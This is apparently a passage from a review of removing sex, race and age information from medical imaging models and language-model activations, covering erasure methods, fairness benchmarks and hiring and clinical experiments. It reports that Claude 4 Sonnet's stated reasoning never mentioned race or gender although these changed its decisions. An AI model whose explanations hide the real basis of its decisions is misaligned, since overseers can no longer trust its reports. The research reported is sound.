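Askari and Golnari tested whether one removal could improve both fairness and privacy. They sampled 15,000 patients from CheXpert, with 44,622 X-rays, and computed embeddings with three frozen models: BiomedCLIP, DINOv2 and RAD-DINO. They then used LEACE to erase sex, race and age together from the BiomedCLIP and RAD-DINO embeddings, and trained new probes on each patient's average embedding. The table gives AUROCs before and after erasure.

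| Embeddings and probe | Age | Race | Sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP, linear | 0.746 → 0.442 | 0.704 → 0.512 | 0.893 → 0.564 |
| BiomedCLIP, neural network | 0.820 → 0.561 | 0.683 → 0.591 | 0.914 → 0.794 |
| RAD-DINO, linear | 0.872 → 0.511 | 0.802 → 0.541 | 0.998 → 0.683 |
| RAD-DINO, neural network | 0.853 → 0.692 | 0.804 → 0.666 | 0.998 → 0.994 |

After LEACE, a small neural network could still identify sex from the RAD-DINO embeddings almost perfectly. Even the linear probe reached 0.683, possibly because Askari and Golnari fitted LEACE on individual X-rays but probed patient averages. A patient with ten X-rays counts ten times in the fit and once in the probe, so equalising the male and female averages across X-rays can leave them unequal across patients.

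Erasure barely changed how well an attacker could tell whether a disease classifier's training data included a given X-ray. The test used 200 classifiers, each trained on a random half of 10,500 patients. The attack compares how confidently a classifier gives the X-ray's correct labels with the behavior of classifiers trained with and without that X-ray. On RAD-DINO embeddings, the attack's AUROC went from 0.694 before erasure to 0.695 after it against linear classifiers, and from 0.907 to 0.913 against small neural networks. On BiomedCLIP embeddings, it stayed at 0.568 against linear classifiers and went from 0.698 to 0.700 against small neural networks.

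Patients whose sex, race or age was easier to read were no more exposed to the attack. On CheXpert, the correlation between readability and exposure was at most 0.035 in absolute value in all 72 combinations of attribute, model, classifier type and random seed, after adjusting for factors such as how unusual the patient was. Shortening the training reduced exposure much more than erasure did. On RAD-DINO, training a neural network for 5 passes through the data instead of 30 lowered the attack's AUROC from 0.907 to 0.694, with no loss of diagnostic performance.

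Erasure changed how the neural-network classifiers treated different age groups. The table shows how many percentage points higher the rate of underdiagnosis (calling ill patients healthy) was in each age group than in the largest one.

| Comparison | BiomedCLIP | RAD-DINO |
|---|---|---|
| Under 40, against 60 to 80 | 16.7 → 5.4 | 13.6 → 10.1 |
| 40 to 60, against 60 to 80 | 8.6 → 3.5 | 6.9 → 5.1 |
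| Black, against White | 9.5 → 4.4 | 10.6 → 9.6 |

The gap for patients under 40 narrowed by two thirds on BiomedCLIP and by a quarter on RAD-DINO. Erasure had also removed more of the age information from BiomedCLIP, which fits the idea that the classifiers had been using that information, though two models are too few to establish a pattern. The BiomedCLIP gap reversed for patients aged 80 and over, whom classifiers missed 2.7 points less often than patients aged 60 to 80 before erasure and 3.5 points more often afterwards. Diagnostic AUROC fell by about 0.02 on BiomedCLIP and 0.01 on RAD-DINO.

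These fairness results rest on three random seeds, each with a new split of the patients, so the confidence intervals are crude. The interval for the narrowing of the under-40 gap on BiomedCLIP runs from 7.3 to 15.3 points. The interval for the change in the Black–White gap includes zero. Askari and Golnari also fitted LEACE on all 15,000 patients, including those in the test set, because they wanted to study the effect of erasure rather than propose a method for hospitals. A hospital can't fit LEACE on future patients, so it should expect more linear leakage and perhaps a different effect on the gaps. The experiment also can't show whether complete removal would affect the membership attack, because so much nonlinear information about sex survived.

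### Testing a removal

In a sound test, the tester trains new attackers on the eraser's output after the eraser is final. These should include neural networks and simpler nonlinear methods, each tuned as hard as a real attacker would tune it. As in the tests by He and colleagues, each attacker should be given the diagnosis and trained on different patients from those used to fit the eraser or measure the result, with all of a patient's X-rays in the same set. The tester also needs to probe any layers that come after the edit and repeat the attacks after any retraining.

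Kumar and colleagues add a check for damage, which is to apply the method to a classifier that doesn't use the attribute and confirm that it still doesn't afterwards. They measure reliance on the attribute among people who go against the usual association, such as male nurses and female surgeons:

|1 − accuracy of the tested classifier / accuracy of a clean classifier|

If a clean classifier correctly labels 80% of these people and the tested one 60%, the score is 0.25. Cerrato and colleagues also recommend testing on data with a known distribution, which gives a rigorous baseline for how much information remains.

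One successful attack refutes a claim that a hospital's embeddings hide an attribute, but failed attacks support the claim only against similar attackers. Whether diagnoses are fair depends on what the deployed classifier does with the embedding. In Cerrato and colleagues' tests on the COMPAS data, the adversarial method made fair predictions from representations that still revealed the sensitive attribute. On the erased RAD-DINO embeddings, a neural network could predict sex with an AUROC of 0.994 and race with only 0.666. Yet underdiagnosis hardly differed between men and women, while it was almost 10 points higher for Black patients than for White patients.

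## What removal has done to diagnostic models

Privacy aside, the case for removing race or sex from a diagnostic model depends on how removal affects patients' diagnoses. Jones and colleagues proved that when a model's test patients resemble its training patients, removing information that standard training would have used makes diagnosis worse.

### A proof about familiar patients

The proof uses the team's causal scheme, in which a dataset is unbiased if an image's attribute features add nothing to a prediction from its disease features.

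The first possibility is that removal takes out attribute features that standard training would have encoded. Jones and colleagues assume that standard training encodes the features that help predict the label and no others. If so, the attribute features must have helped predict it, which means the training data are biased.

Now suppose that removal also costs nothing on the test data. A representation that is independent of the attribute can depend only on the disease features X_Z, while the whole image also contains the attribute features X_A. The information that the image contains about the label Y is

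I(Y; X_Z, X_A) = I(Y; X_Z) + I(Y; X_A | X_Z)

where I is mutual information. The representation can keep at most the first term on the right. It loses nothing only if the second term is zero, which means that the test data are unbiased. If the training and test data have the same distribution, they can't be biased and unbiased at once, so at least one of the two suppositions is false.

In the earlier example of 100 men and 100 women, a faint shadow meant a 67% risk of effusion for a man and 43% for a woman. A model that can't use sex would give both 56%, which is too low for the man and too high for the woman. At another hospital, where 30% of each sex has an effusion, 56% is correct for both and the model that uses sex is wrong.

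The assumption about standard training describes an ideal network with unlimited data. Real networks keep many features they don't need, and even the random network that Glocker and colleagues tested encoded some information about race. Removal might delete such features without losing anything useful, and Jones and colleagues accept that it could even help a network with too little training data. But the second half of the proof doesn't depend on this assumption, so removal still discards useful information whenever the test data are biased. The proof doesn't quantify this loss, and it concerns information about all patients together, so a model could lose information and still have a smaller gap between groups.

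### 660 training runs

To test the theory, Jones and colleagues trained 660 networks on five public datasets: two of chest X-rays (CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR), two of skin lesions (HAM10000 and Fitzpatrick17k) and one of retinal photographs (PAPILA). The attributes were sex, race, age and skin type. For each of 11 combinations of dataset and attribute, they compared standard training with an adversarial method and a class-conditional version of that method.

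The researchers treated the original data as unbiased and made three versions of each training set that were biased against one group (women, non-White patients, older patients or patients with darker skin). They blurred half of that group's images of disease in the first version, deleted half in the second, and labelled half as healthy in the third. They did not alter the test images.

When the training images were unaltered too, removal lowered accuracy or left it about the same for both groups in all 11 combinations. When the training data were biased, removal helped the disadvantaged group mainly if the team had blurred that group's images and the attribute was easy to predict from the raw images (high subgroup separability). It did little if the team had deleted or mislabelled cases. Where separability was low, removal substantially lowered accuracy for both groups. The class-conditional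 method gave the same pattern.

Jones and colleagues suggest that an attribute that is hard for a model to detect may share more of its features with the disease, so training that suppresses the attribute also makes the disease harder to detect. They also point out that removal helps only if the training data contain a bias that will be absent from future patients' data, and hospitals rarely know their biases that well. A hospital that had unbiased data to check against could train on them instead.

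### Benchmarks and levelling down

The proof helps to explain the earlier results of *MEDFAIR* (Zong, Yang and Hospedales, 2022), which trained over 7,000 models to compare standard training with ten other methods on ten medical imaging datasets. Five of the methods try to remove the attribute from the representation. None of the ten was significantly better than standard training on overall AUROC, the AUROC of the worst-served group or the gap between groups, whether the test images came from the training source or a different one.

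SWAD, the method that ranked highest for overall and worst-group AUROC, averages a network's weights over the course of training and doesn't use the attribute. Among networks with standard training, selecting a model for its results on the worst-served group significantly improved that group's AUROC without significantly lowering the overall AUROC.

Rank tests across datasets can miss small effects, so MEDFAIR doesn't prove that the methods do nothing. Differences in dataset size may also explain part of the link with separability. All five datasets that Jones and colleagues used are in MEDFAIR, where they range from 420 to 370,955 images.

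Some methods narrow a gap between groups by levelling down, which means making results worse for the better-served group. Zong and colleagues report that Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, found that large image classifiers typically reached equality this way, and that in practice results often got worse for both groups. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, explain that levelling down happens because a rule such as equal true-positive rates can be met by either raising the lower rate or reducing the higher one, and reducing the higher one often loses the least accuracy.

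*Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of removal on diagnosis from skin lesion images, chest X-rays and eye scans for glaucoma. It compared adversarial removal with the opposite strategy, which trains the representation to keep the groups apart and fits a separate classifier for each group. A group's own classifier is used only if it does at least as well as the standard model on validation data. Each cell of the table lists results for standard training, adversarial removal and group-specific models, in that order.

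| Dataset and attribute | AUROC of the worst-served group | Gap in AUROC between groups |
|---|---|---|
| HAM10000 (skin), sex | 0.828 / 0.829 / 0.835 | 0.028 / 0.017 / 0.027 |
| HAM10000 (skin), age | 0.751 / 0.729 / 0.760 | 0.131 / 0.153 / 0.122 |
| MIMIC-CXR, sex | 0.815 / 0.794 / 0.819 | 0.015 / 0.013 / 0.013 |
| MIMIC-CXR, race | 0.817 / 0.813 / 0.822 | 0.004 / 0.002 / 0.003 |
| Harvard-GF (glaucoma), sex | 0.805 / 0.818 / 0.812 | 0.024 / 0.014 / 0.018 |
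| Harvard-GF (glaucoma), race | 0.781 / 0.783 / 0.786 | 0.066 / 0.067 / 0.061 |

Adversarial removal lowered overall AUROC in five of the six comparisons. On MIMIC-CXR, it narrowed the gap between the sexes by 0.002 but lowered AUROC for both, by 0.021 for the worse-served sex and 0.023 for the other. For age groups in the skin data, the gap widened and the worst-served group lost accuracy. Removal did help the worse-served group in the glaucoma data when the attribute was sex. The group-specific models helped the worst-served group every time, but by less than 0.01, and they require each patient's group at the time of diagnosis.

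### Stronger encoding, wider gaps

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, reported better results for removal. They trained 3,456 networks on X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, each to detect one of four labels: effusion, pneumothorax, an enlarged heart or no finding. They measured how well a linear probe could predict an attribute from each network's representation, and how much underdiagnosis rates differed between two groups, such as patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 or over. With standard training, the rates for these age groups differed by up to 30 percentage points.

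Networks that encoded an attribute more strongly had wider gaps. The article reports this correlation for five combinations of task and attribute, ranging from 0.59 (pneumothorax and sex) to 0.82 ("no finding" and age). Yang and colleagues conclude that encoding leads to unfairness, although they note that a network can encode an attribute without using it.

Accurate use of age could produce the same correlation. Suppose an enlarged heart is more common in patients over 80. A network that recognises age predicts higher risks for them, so at a shared threshold it misses fewer of the ill patients over 80 and more of the ill patients under 40. The better it recognises age, the wider this gap becomes, even if every risk it predicts is accurate. The calibration results fit this explanation. In the no-finding task, networks with smaller gaps in underdiagnosis had larger differences in calibration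 between groups, with correlations of −0.85 for age, −0.73 for sex and −0.64 for race.

Yang and colleagues also tried to correct the gaps. With standard training, the networks that detected an enlarged heart had a gap of about 20 points between the youngest and oldest adults. Adversarial removal could close this gap with a similar AUROC, but removal wasn't necessary. GroupDRO, which concentrates training on whichever group has the highest loss and doesn't try to hide the attribute, could do the same.

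These results are compatible with MEDFAIR's. Yang and colleagues measured error rates at one threshold. Errors can shift between groups even if the network gets no better at telling ill patients from healthy ones. MEDFAIR's main comparison used AUROC, which depends on that ability. The corrections also had drawbacks that AUROC didn't show. For the no-finding and effusion tasks, fairer networks had lower average precision and F1 scores. Both measure how well a classifier finds positive cases without raising false alarms.

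The gaps between groups vary in size with the kind of image. *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the study's preprint, reports a gap of 43 points between age groups in detecting retinal disease. For skin lesions, the gaps were under 2 points, and standard training was already about as good as the corrections.

### When the model moves to another hospital

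Yang and colleagues next tested the Boston networks on X-rays from five other collections, from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. Networks with a higher AUROC in Boston tended to have a higher AUROC elsewhere, but fairness transferred much less reliably. The correlation between a network's fairness gap in Boston and its gap elsewhere was 0.98 for effusion and age. It was −0.50 for pneumothorax and the combination of sex and race, so networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Of 16 combinations of task and attribute, five had a negative correlation and three had a weak positive one.

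The reason is that a new hospital affects each group's error rate differently:

gap elsewhere = gap at the training hospital + change for group 1 − change for group 2

One network trained on CheXpert to recognise X-rays with no finding had a gap of only 0.1 points between the sexes in its rate of underdiagnosis on that dataset. On MIMIC-CXR, the rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, widening the gap to 3.2 points. Closing the original gap does not control these changes, which depend on the new hospital's patients, machines and labels. Choosing the network with the smallest gap out of many also favours networks that happened to do well on the patients used for the choice.

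Yang and colleagues got better results by picking networks whose representations revealed the least about the attribute, among those with an AUROC close to that of the best standard network. Over 42 combinations of external dataset, task and attribute, these had smaller gaps on average than the networks with the smallest gaps in Boston. Among the training methods, adversarial removal gave the smallest average gap. This is some of the best evidence in favour of removal, and it comes from the case that the futility proof doesn't cover, where test patients differ from training patients.

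The advantage may be small. Trafton's MIT News article, *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, describes the adversarially trained networks as slightly fairer on new patients than those trained with methods like GroupDRO. The journal article gives p-values as low as 10⁻¹¹⁷, which 42 results can't produce. The tests evidently counted 1,000 random resamples of the results as separate observations, so these values greatly overstate the certainty.

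### Trials from 2025 and 2026

*Representation Disentanglement for Fair Chest X-ray Diagnosis* (Sun, Li and Sun, October 2026) proposed a method that separates disease from demographics within one network. The network produces two representations of each X-ray, one trained to predict disease and the other to predict age, sex and ethnicity. Training penalises correlations between the two among patients with the same diagnosis. It also penalises similarity in how the two representations space patients apart, so that patients who are close in the demographic representation need not be close in the disease one. A further term pulls together the representations of patients from different groups who have the same diagnosis and similar signs of it. After training, the model uses only the disease representation.

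The team tested the method on 34,809 CheXpert images, divided into eight groups by age, sex and ethnicity. The table shows averages over the same four tasks that Yang and colleagues used.

| Method | AUROC | Equalized-odds gap | Gap in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.838 | 15.4 points | 0.060 |
| GroupDRO | 0.821 | 12.4 points | 0.054 |
| Adversarial removal | 0.818 | 15.7 points | 0.056 |
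| Disentanglement | 0.834 | 10.9 points | 0.050 |

Disentanglement narrowed the equalized-odds gap by 30% with little loss of accuracy, but it removed only a little demographic information. A neural network could still predict sex from the disease representation with 82.5% accuracy, compared with 86.2% after standard training. The accuracy of predicting age fell from 72.3% to 69.4%, and that of predicting ethnicity from 62.0% to 59.4%. Sun and colleagues also introduced a measure of the similarity between the disease representation and a purely demographic one, which fell by 59% even though the attributes remained nearly as predictable as before.

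The parts of the method depended on each other. The equalized-odds gap was 17.7 points without the penalties on correlation and distance, wider than with standard training, and 14.3 points without the term that pulls similar patients together. All the test images came from CheXpert, the collection used for training, so the study can't show whether the improvement would hold at another hospital.

Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, varied the mix of patients in the training data. They compared standard training with an adversarial network and a "reinforcing" one, which learns to predict the patient's sex or age alongside the diagnosis. When women made up at least half of the training patients, both alternatives to standard training narrowed or closed the performance gap between the sexes. When most of the training patients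 were men, neither helped much, and the networks still did better on men. For age, all three methods performed about the same and always did best on the youngest patients, even when older patients were more common in the training data.

Removal is easier in pathology, where models can recognise which hospital a tissue image came from. *Hospital-Specific Bias in Patch-Based Pathology Models* (2025) reports that adversarial training removed signs of the hospital and preserved accuracy on disease. Those signs come from how a hospital prepares and scans its samples, so a model can lose them without losing biological information, which isn't always true of sex or age.

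*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) finds that a carefully tuned standard model can match or outperform models trained with specialised bias-mitigation methods. On several datasets, randomly altering the training images improved both fairness and accuracy, although the technique wasn't designed for fairness.

### Does encoding cause the gaps?

The correlation that Yang and colleagues found has two possible explanations. Encoding an attribute may cause unequal diagnoses, in which case removing it should help. Or differences between groups in disease, image quality or labelling may cause both the encoding and the unequal diagnoses, and removing the attribute would leave those differences in place.

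Some evidence supports the first reading, such as the narrower age gaps that Askari and Golnari found after linear erasure. Other results are hard to reconcile with it. Tan and colleagues' group-specific models encode the group on purpose, yet they had smaller gaps than models trained the standard way. In Raumanns and colleagues' skin study, training a network to predict sex narrowed the gap, and so did training it to hide sex. Parikh and colleagues also argue that decodability alone doesn't explain unfairness.

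An experiment can separate the two readings if it varies how strongly a model encodes the attribute with the data held fixed, and also varies the data with the encoding held fixed. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) did both in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*. They trained networks to detect effusion in the NIH X-rays and added a second prediction layer for age. A training setting controlled whether the shared representation was pushed to encode age more strongly or more weakly. They trained five networks at each of 25 settings and measured unfairness by how steeply the true-positive and false-positive rates changed with age.

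The team repeated this on three versions of the training data. In the original version, patients with an effusion were slightly older on average than patients without one. The second version exaggerated that difference, and the third removed it.

| Training data | Difference in average age | Correlation between encoding of age and unfairness |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | 0.22 |
| Biased | 11.2 years | 0.67 |
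| Balanced | about 0 | −0.12 (not significant) |

Encoding age more strongly made the networks less fair only when the training data linked age to effusion. Among networks that encoded age about equally well, predicting it with an average error of 8.5 to 9.5 years, error rates changed by about 1.6% per decade of age after balanced training and by 47% after biased training. A network must encode age to use it as a shortcut, but whether it uses the shortcut depends on that link in the data.

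This also affects the choice of remedy. With the biased data, suppressing age roughly halved the unfairness but slightly reduced performance. Balancing the original data made the networks fairer without lowering AUROC, which was 0.882 before balancing and 0.883 after.

The same test gave different results for other models. Among networks that detect an enlarged heart on CheXpert X-rays, those that encoded race more strongly tended to be less fair (a correlation of 0.47), and some of the fairer networks were as accurate as the original. A skin classifier encoded age well and missed acne, which was strongly associated with age, more often in older patients. Yet changing how strongly it encoded age had no significant effect on unfairness. Removing age would not fix the other causes that Brown and colleagues suggest for gaps like this one, such as a condition that looks different in some groups,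 too few examples of it, or poor labels.

The two outcomes are closer than their labels suggest. The correlation for acne was 0.18 (p = 0.07), while the 0.22 in the original effusion data counted as a shortcut. As with amnesic probing, suppressing age can change error rates by damaging disease features that overlap with it. Suppressing an unrelated trait just as strongly would show how much of the change comes from that damage.

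## Removing race and sex from the activations of language models

Most hospitals and employers write instructions for a language model that someone else trained, so a removal method has to work while the model runs. Ablation does this by editing the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally.

### Editing a model while it runs

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a separate list of activations for each token at every layer. Karvonen and Marks moved activations along an estimated direction to the midpoint between two groups. They did this for every token at every layer, which makes it harder for later layers to rebuild the attribute. They estimated the directions for race and gender from short synthetic scenarios, such as hiring and credit decisions, in versions that describe people from different groups. They then divided each number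 in a direction by the standard deviation of the corresponding activation and scaled the result to length 1.

After erasing an attribute from embeddings, researchers usually train a new classifier, which can adapt to the edit. In a running model, the later layers still have weights fitted to the original activations, so a crude edit can break the model, as outright deletion did with Gemma-3.

The edit doesn't equalise the groups' average activations, and it doesn't need to, because only the model's decisions matter here. For example, if two groups' averages differ by (1, 1) and the two components have standard deviations of 1 and 2, the estimated direction is proportional to (1, 0.5). After the edit, the averages still differ by (−0.2, 0.4), which a linear probe could detect. LEACE would remove this difference, but fitting LEACE requires attribute labels for the activations, and Karvonen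 and Marks note that these often don't exist for individual tokens.

### Screening job applicants

Karvonen and Marks took 111 real CVs from information technology, varied the names to suggest a Black or White man or woman, and asked language models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four warnings against bias. The warnings worked in a simple prompt, where the open models' interview rates for Black and White candidates differed by less than about 2 percentage points.

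The warnings stopped working when the researchers made the prompt more like a real employer's by adding a company's name, location and description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Differences between groups then reached 12 points. Mistral Small 24B's gap grew from 2 points to 11. Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when the prompt included Meta's company description. Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also included the top-10% instruction.

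All these gaps favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men, even after the researchers deleted the phrases about diversity from Meta's description. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) compared 14 models on 24,024 pairs each and found that racial bias had reversed direction across model generations. Only one model favoured White-sounding names, while gaps in the other direction ranged from 0.4 to 3.0 points. An edit that moves both groups to the same midpoint is useful here because it can be applied without knowing in advance which group a model favours.

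Changing the candidate's apparent race or gender changed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision on 63 CVs. Neither race nor gender appeared in its reasoning for these CVs, so reading the reasoning didn't expose the bias.

The edit reduced the gaps in four open models to under 1 point in most cases and under 2.5 in all. It also worked on CVs that had no names but listed an alumni group at either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly White one of similar standing (Georgetown or Emory). The race direction came from texts unrelated to colleges, so this result suggests that the models were inferring race from the college, which deleting names from CVs would not have prevented.

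Removing race and sex lowered accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. In settings that had shown no bias, the average acceptance rate changed by at most 1.8 points. The models could still have lost facts that depend on sex without much effect on an average over many subjects, but losing those facts would rarely matter when screening CVs.

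Removal is easy to justify in this setting. Two CVs that differ only in the candidate's apparent race or sex should get the same answer, so any difference between the answers is an error. The experiment was simpler than real hiring, since the prompts usually had no detailed job description and the study covered only Black and White candidates.

### Describing patients

For a clinical model, the ideal gap is often not zero. In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) asked the open model OLMo-7B-Instruct to write short descriptions of patients with a given disease. The table compares the patients it described with figures from US studies.

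| Disease | Group | Share in the model's descriptions | Share of US patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcoidosis (an inflammatory disease) | Women | 98% | 64% |
| Multiple sclerosis | Women | 94% | 76% |
| Sarcoidosis | Black | 69% | 38% |
| Hepatitis B | Asian | 74% | 21% |

The model exaggerates real differences. If it lost everything it had learned about sex and sarcoidosis through an edit, the model might describe men and women equally often, which would also be wrong.

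To find where the model represents a patient's sex, Ahsan and colleagues copied activations from the sentence "The patient is Male" into the model while it processed a request to describe a patient. Copying them into a single middle layer, at double strength or more, made the model describe every patient with sarcoidosis or multiple sclerosis as male, and the text stayed fluent. Activations from the word "prostate" in a request about prostate cancer had the same effect. They also changed the pronouns in 25 of 26 sentences about workers such as nurses and secretaries.

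The model seems to use much the same signal for a medical fact and for a stereotype about jobs. Removing that signal to stop the stereotype could also weaken the link between prostate cancer and men, which is the kind of damage SPLINCE was designed to avoid in Llama models.

Race was harder to change. It affected activations in both early and middle layers, and copying activations into several neighbouring layers worked better than copying them into just one.

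The same technique can measure how much a model's clinical judgements depend on an attribute. Ahsan and colleagues took 1,000 hospital summaries of women with anxiety, removed the gendered words, and asked the model whether each patient was at risk of depression. Inserting "female" activations instead of "male" ones raised the share of "yes" answers by 3.5 percentage points, and inserting "Black" instead of "White" raised it by about 8. Doctors diagnose depression more often in women, so it isn't obvious how large the difference between the sexes should be.

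### Deleting race features in clinical tasks

In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) tried to suppress race in two small Gemma-2 models. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a list of about 16,000. Ideally, each feature corresponds to a recognisable concept.

In each model, one feature responded strongly to phrases such as "African American". That feature alone distinguished Black patients' hospital notes from White patients' with an AUROC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one, although only 4.3% of the notes mentioned race. In the smaller model, the feature also responded to preterm labour and high blood pressure in pregnancy, which are more common in Black patients, and to cocaine use, gunshot wounds and imprisonment.

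Strengthening the feature added 51 percentage points to the share of patients whom the smaller model judged at risk of becoming belligerent, and 80 points to the larger model's share. Strengthening a feature for White patients lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 in the larger. None of the models' explanations mentioned race.

Deleting the feature worked fairly well when the models only had to invent a patient with a given condition. The table shows how often the invented patient was Black.

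| Condition | Original model | With a prompt against stereotypes | With the feature deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 99% | 84% | 73% |

Deleting race-related features did much less in realistic tasks. The models read a patient's hospital summary and judged whether the patient was at risk of one of these conditions, or read a medical scenario and decided whether to give pain relief. Ahsan and Wallace made a Black and a White version of each case and compared how strongly the model favored "yes" over "no". All five combinations of model and task showed a racial gap. Deleting seven features in the smaller model and nine in the larger left the gap unchanged in three combinations. In the other two, the gap in log odds narrowed from 0.51 to about 0.46 for fibroids and from 0.18 to about 0.15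 for high blood pressure in pregnancy. Deleting the features at five layers at once worked no better.

A one-sentence instruction not to make assumptions based on race narrowed the gap significantly in four of the five combinations. For cocaine abuse, it overcorrected and made the model more likely to answer "yes" for White patients. The hiring results are a reason for caution, because warnings against bias also worked there until the prompts became more realistic.

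Ahsan and Wallace did not want to remove race from the models altogether, since that could discard relevant clinical information associated with it. They targeted tasks where the answer should depend on the individual patient's history. They suspect that deletion failed because complex tasks spread race over many features and entangle it with clinical concepts. Deleting more features might then damage the model's medical judgement.

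The difference in method could also explain the failure. Ahsan and Wallace deleted a few features at one layer, or at five, while Karvonen and Marks shifted the whole estimated race direction at every layer. Neither team tried its method on the other's task, so we can't tell whether race is harder to remove from clinical models or whether the hiring study used a stronger edit.

### Selective corrections

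Later work supports the idea that race is spread out. In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) had three open models predict patients' race from clinical sentences that mentioned only a language or country. Llama-3.1-8B labelled 395 of 537 White patients as Asian. For the cases with each model's most common error, the team reversed the effect of selected neurons (single units inside a layer). Reversing neurons linked to explicit racial terms eliminated the wrong label and made 75% to 100% of the answers correct, depending on the model. Reversing neurons linked to countries and languages left many errors uncorrected.

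These corrections are weaker evidence than they appear from the percentages. These patients were all White, so suppressing "Asian" or "Black" could produce the right answer without the model using the text any better. Hu and colleagues also didn't test whether the neurons affect diagnosis.

In *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) tested medical classification with a method that leaves gender in the model. They asked Llama-3.1-8B whether discharge summaries showed each of 16 diseases, then changed one word that gave the patient's gender. The answer changed in 9.7% of cases for gout and 53.5% for high blood pressure. The question was what the summary showed, and the evidence in it stayed the same, so these changes are not justified by some of the diseases being more common in one sex.

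The method tracks the model's preference between "yes" and "no" from layer to layer. If the preference grows steadily, the method strengthens it. If an early preference for "yes" barely grows, the method pushes the answer towards "no". Otherwise it leaves the answer alone. It corrected 17.7% of errors and made 1.3% of correct answers wrong, and the share of answers that depended on gender fell from 25.1% to 21.5%. Applying a correction to every document would have made 6.4% of the correct positive answers wrong, compared with 0.1% under the selective rule.

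On a shared subset of the data, the method corrected 146 more answers than it made wrong. Two existing methods that add a fixed direction to the activations had net gains of only 3 and 19. Neither of these two deletes a gender direction, so the comparison doesn't show how an edit like Karvonen and Marks's would perform.

A more direct approach would be to remove sex only when it is irrelevant to the case, but language models judge relevance unreliably. In *Gender Bias in Large Language Models for Healthcare* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B rated the patient's gender relevant in none of the neurology cases when told to act as a woman, in 33% when told to act as a man, and in 50% when assigned no gender. For infectious diseases, the model with no assigned gender rated the patient's gender necessary more often than relevant, which is contradictory.

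A patient's sex can affect a model's diagnoses even when the model doesn't state a sex in its answer. In *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (2026), ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek assigned a sex to patients less often when they could decline to, but their lists of possible diagnoses still changed with the patient's sex.

### Recognising differences that matter

A model that ignores race and sex would pass the hiring test. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) measures what such a model would get wrong, using 16,000 multiple-choice questions in eight sets. The right answer treats groups differently in half of the questions and alike in the other half. One question asks whether a synagogue hiring an executive director may restrict its search to Reform Jews, which US law allows.

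They use two scores:

difference awareness = correct distinctions / questions that call for a distinction

contextual awareness = correct distinctions / (correct distinctions + unwarranted distinctions)

Suppose a model picks the right group on 600 of 1,000 questions that call for a distinction, and wrongly distinguishes between groups on 200 of 1,000 that don't. Its difference awareness is 0.6 and its contextual awareness is 0.75. A model that always treats groups alike has a difference awareness of 0.

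Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on two popular fairness tests that reward equal treatment, but rarely above 0.75 on the new tests. Across ten models, the more capable ones had higher contextual awareness but not higher difference awareness.

Common debiasing prompts, such as a request to avoid stereotypes, lowered difference awareness in nearly every case. For example, a model might correctly answer that women were overrepresented in an occupation, but say that neither sex was when given such a prompt. Prompts that encouraged distinctions raised difference awareness but lowered contextual awareness.

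Training can do better on these questions. *DART* (2026) raised a Llama model's accuracy from 39.0% to 68.8%, though it needed an extra repair stage because gains in accuracy could come with more harmful explanations.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, argue that models can recognise relevant differences but default to equal treatment. They had ten models decide whether a difference between groups mattered before answering. Of the five methods they compared, this one gave the highest difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set. But many models said the difference mattered almost every time. Llama-3-8B said so for at least 98.9% of the questions in every set, although the difference mattered in only half of them. Part of the gain may therefore come from models distinguishing between groups more often, whether or not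 the difference matters.

The same study provides some evidence of how ablation could affect this ability. On questions about affirmative action, Zhang and colleagues switched off the 100 neurons in each layer that responded most when the model was told that a difference between groups mattered. Difference awareness fell by about 17% on average, much more than after switching off random neurons. These neurons relate to the decision to treat groups differently, which is different from representing race or sex.

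Wang and colleagues tested prompts and left out medical reasons for treating groups differently. Karvonen and Marks tested an edit, but only in cases where groups deserve equal treatment. A hospital considering such an edit would need to test it both on cases where sex should not affect the model's answer, such as high blood pressure already documented in a patient's notes, and on cases where it should, such as a heart measurement whose normal range differs between men and women.

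## When removal is the wrong goal

Doctors often use formulas to estimate a patient's risk or organ function from a few facts about the patient. Some of these formulas include race, and a growing number of medical specialties and institutions have moved away from them, according to KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026). The effect of removing race is easier to trace in a formula than in a neural network, because race is a single term in the formula, while information about race can be spread across many of the network's features.

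### Kidney function

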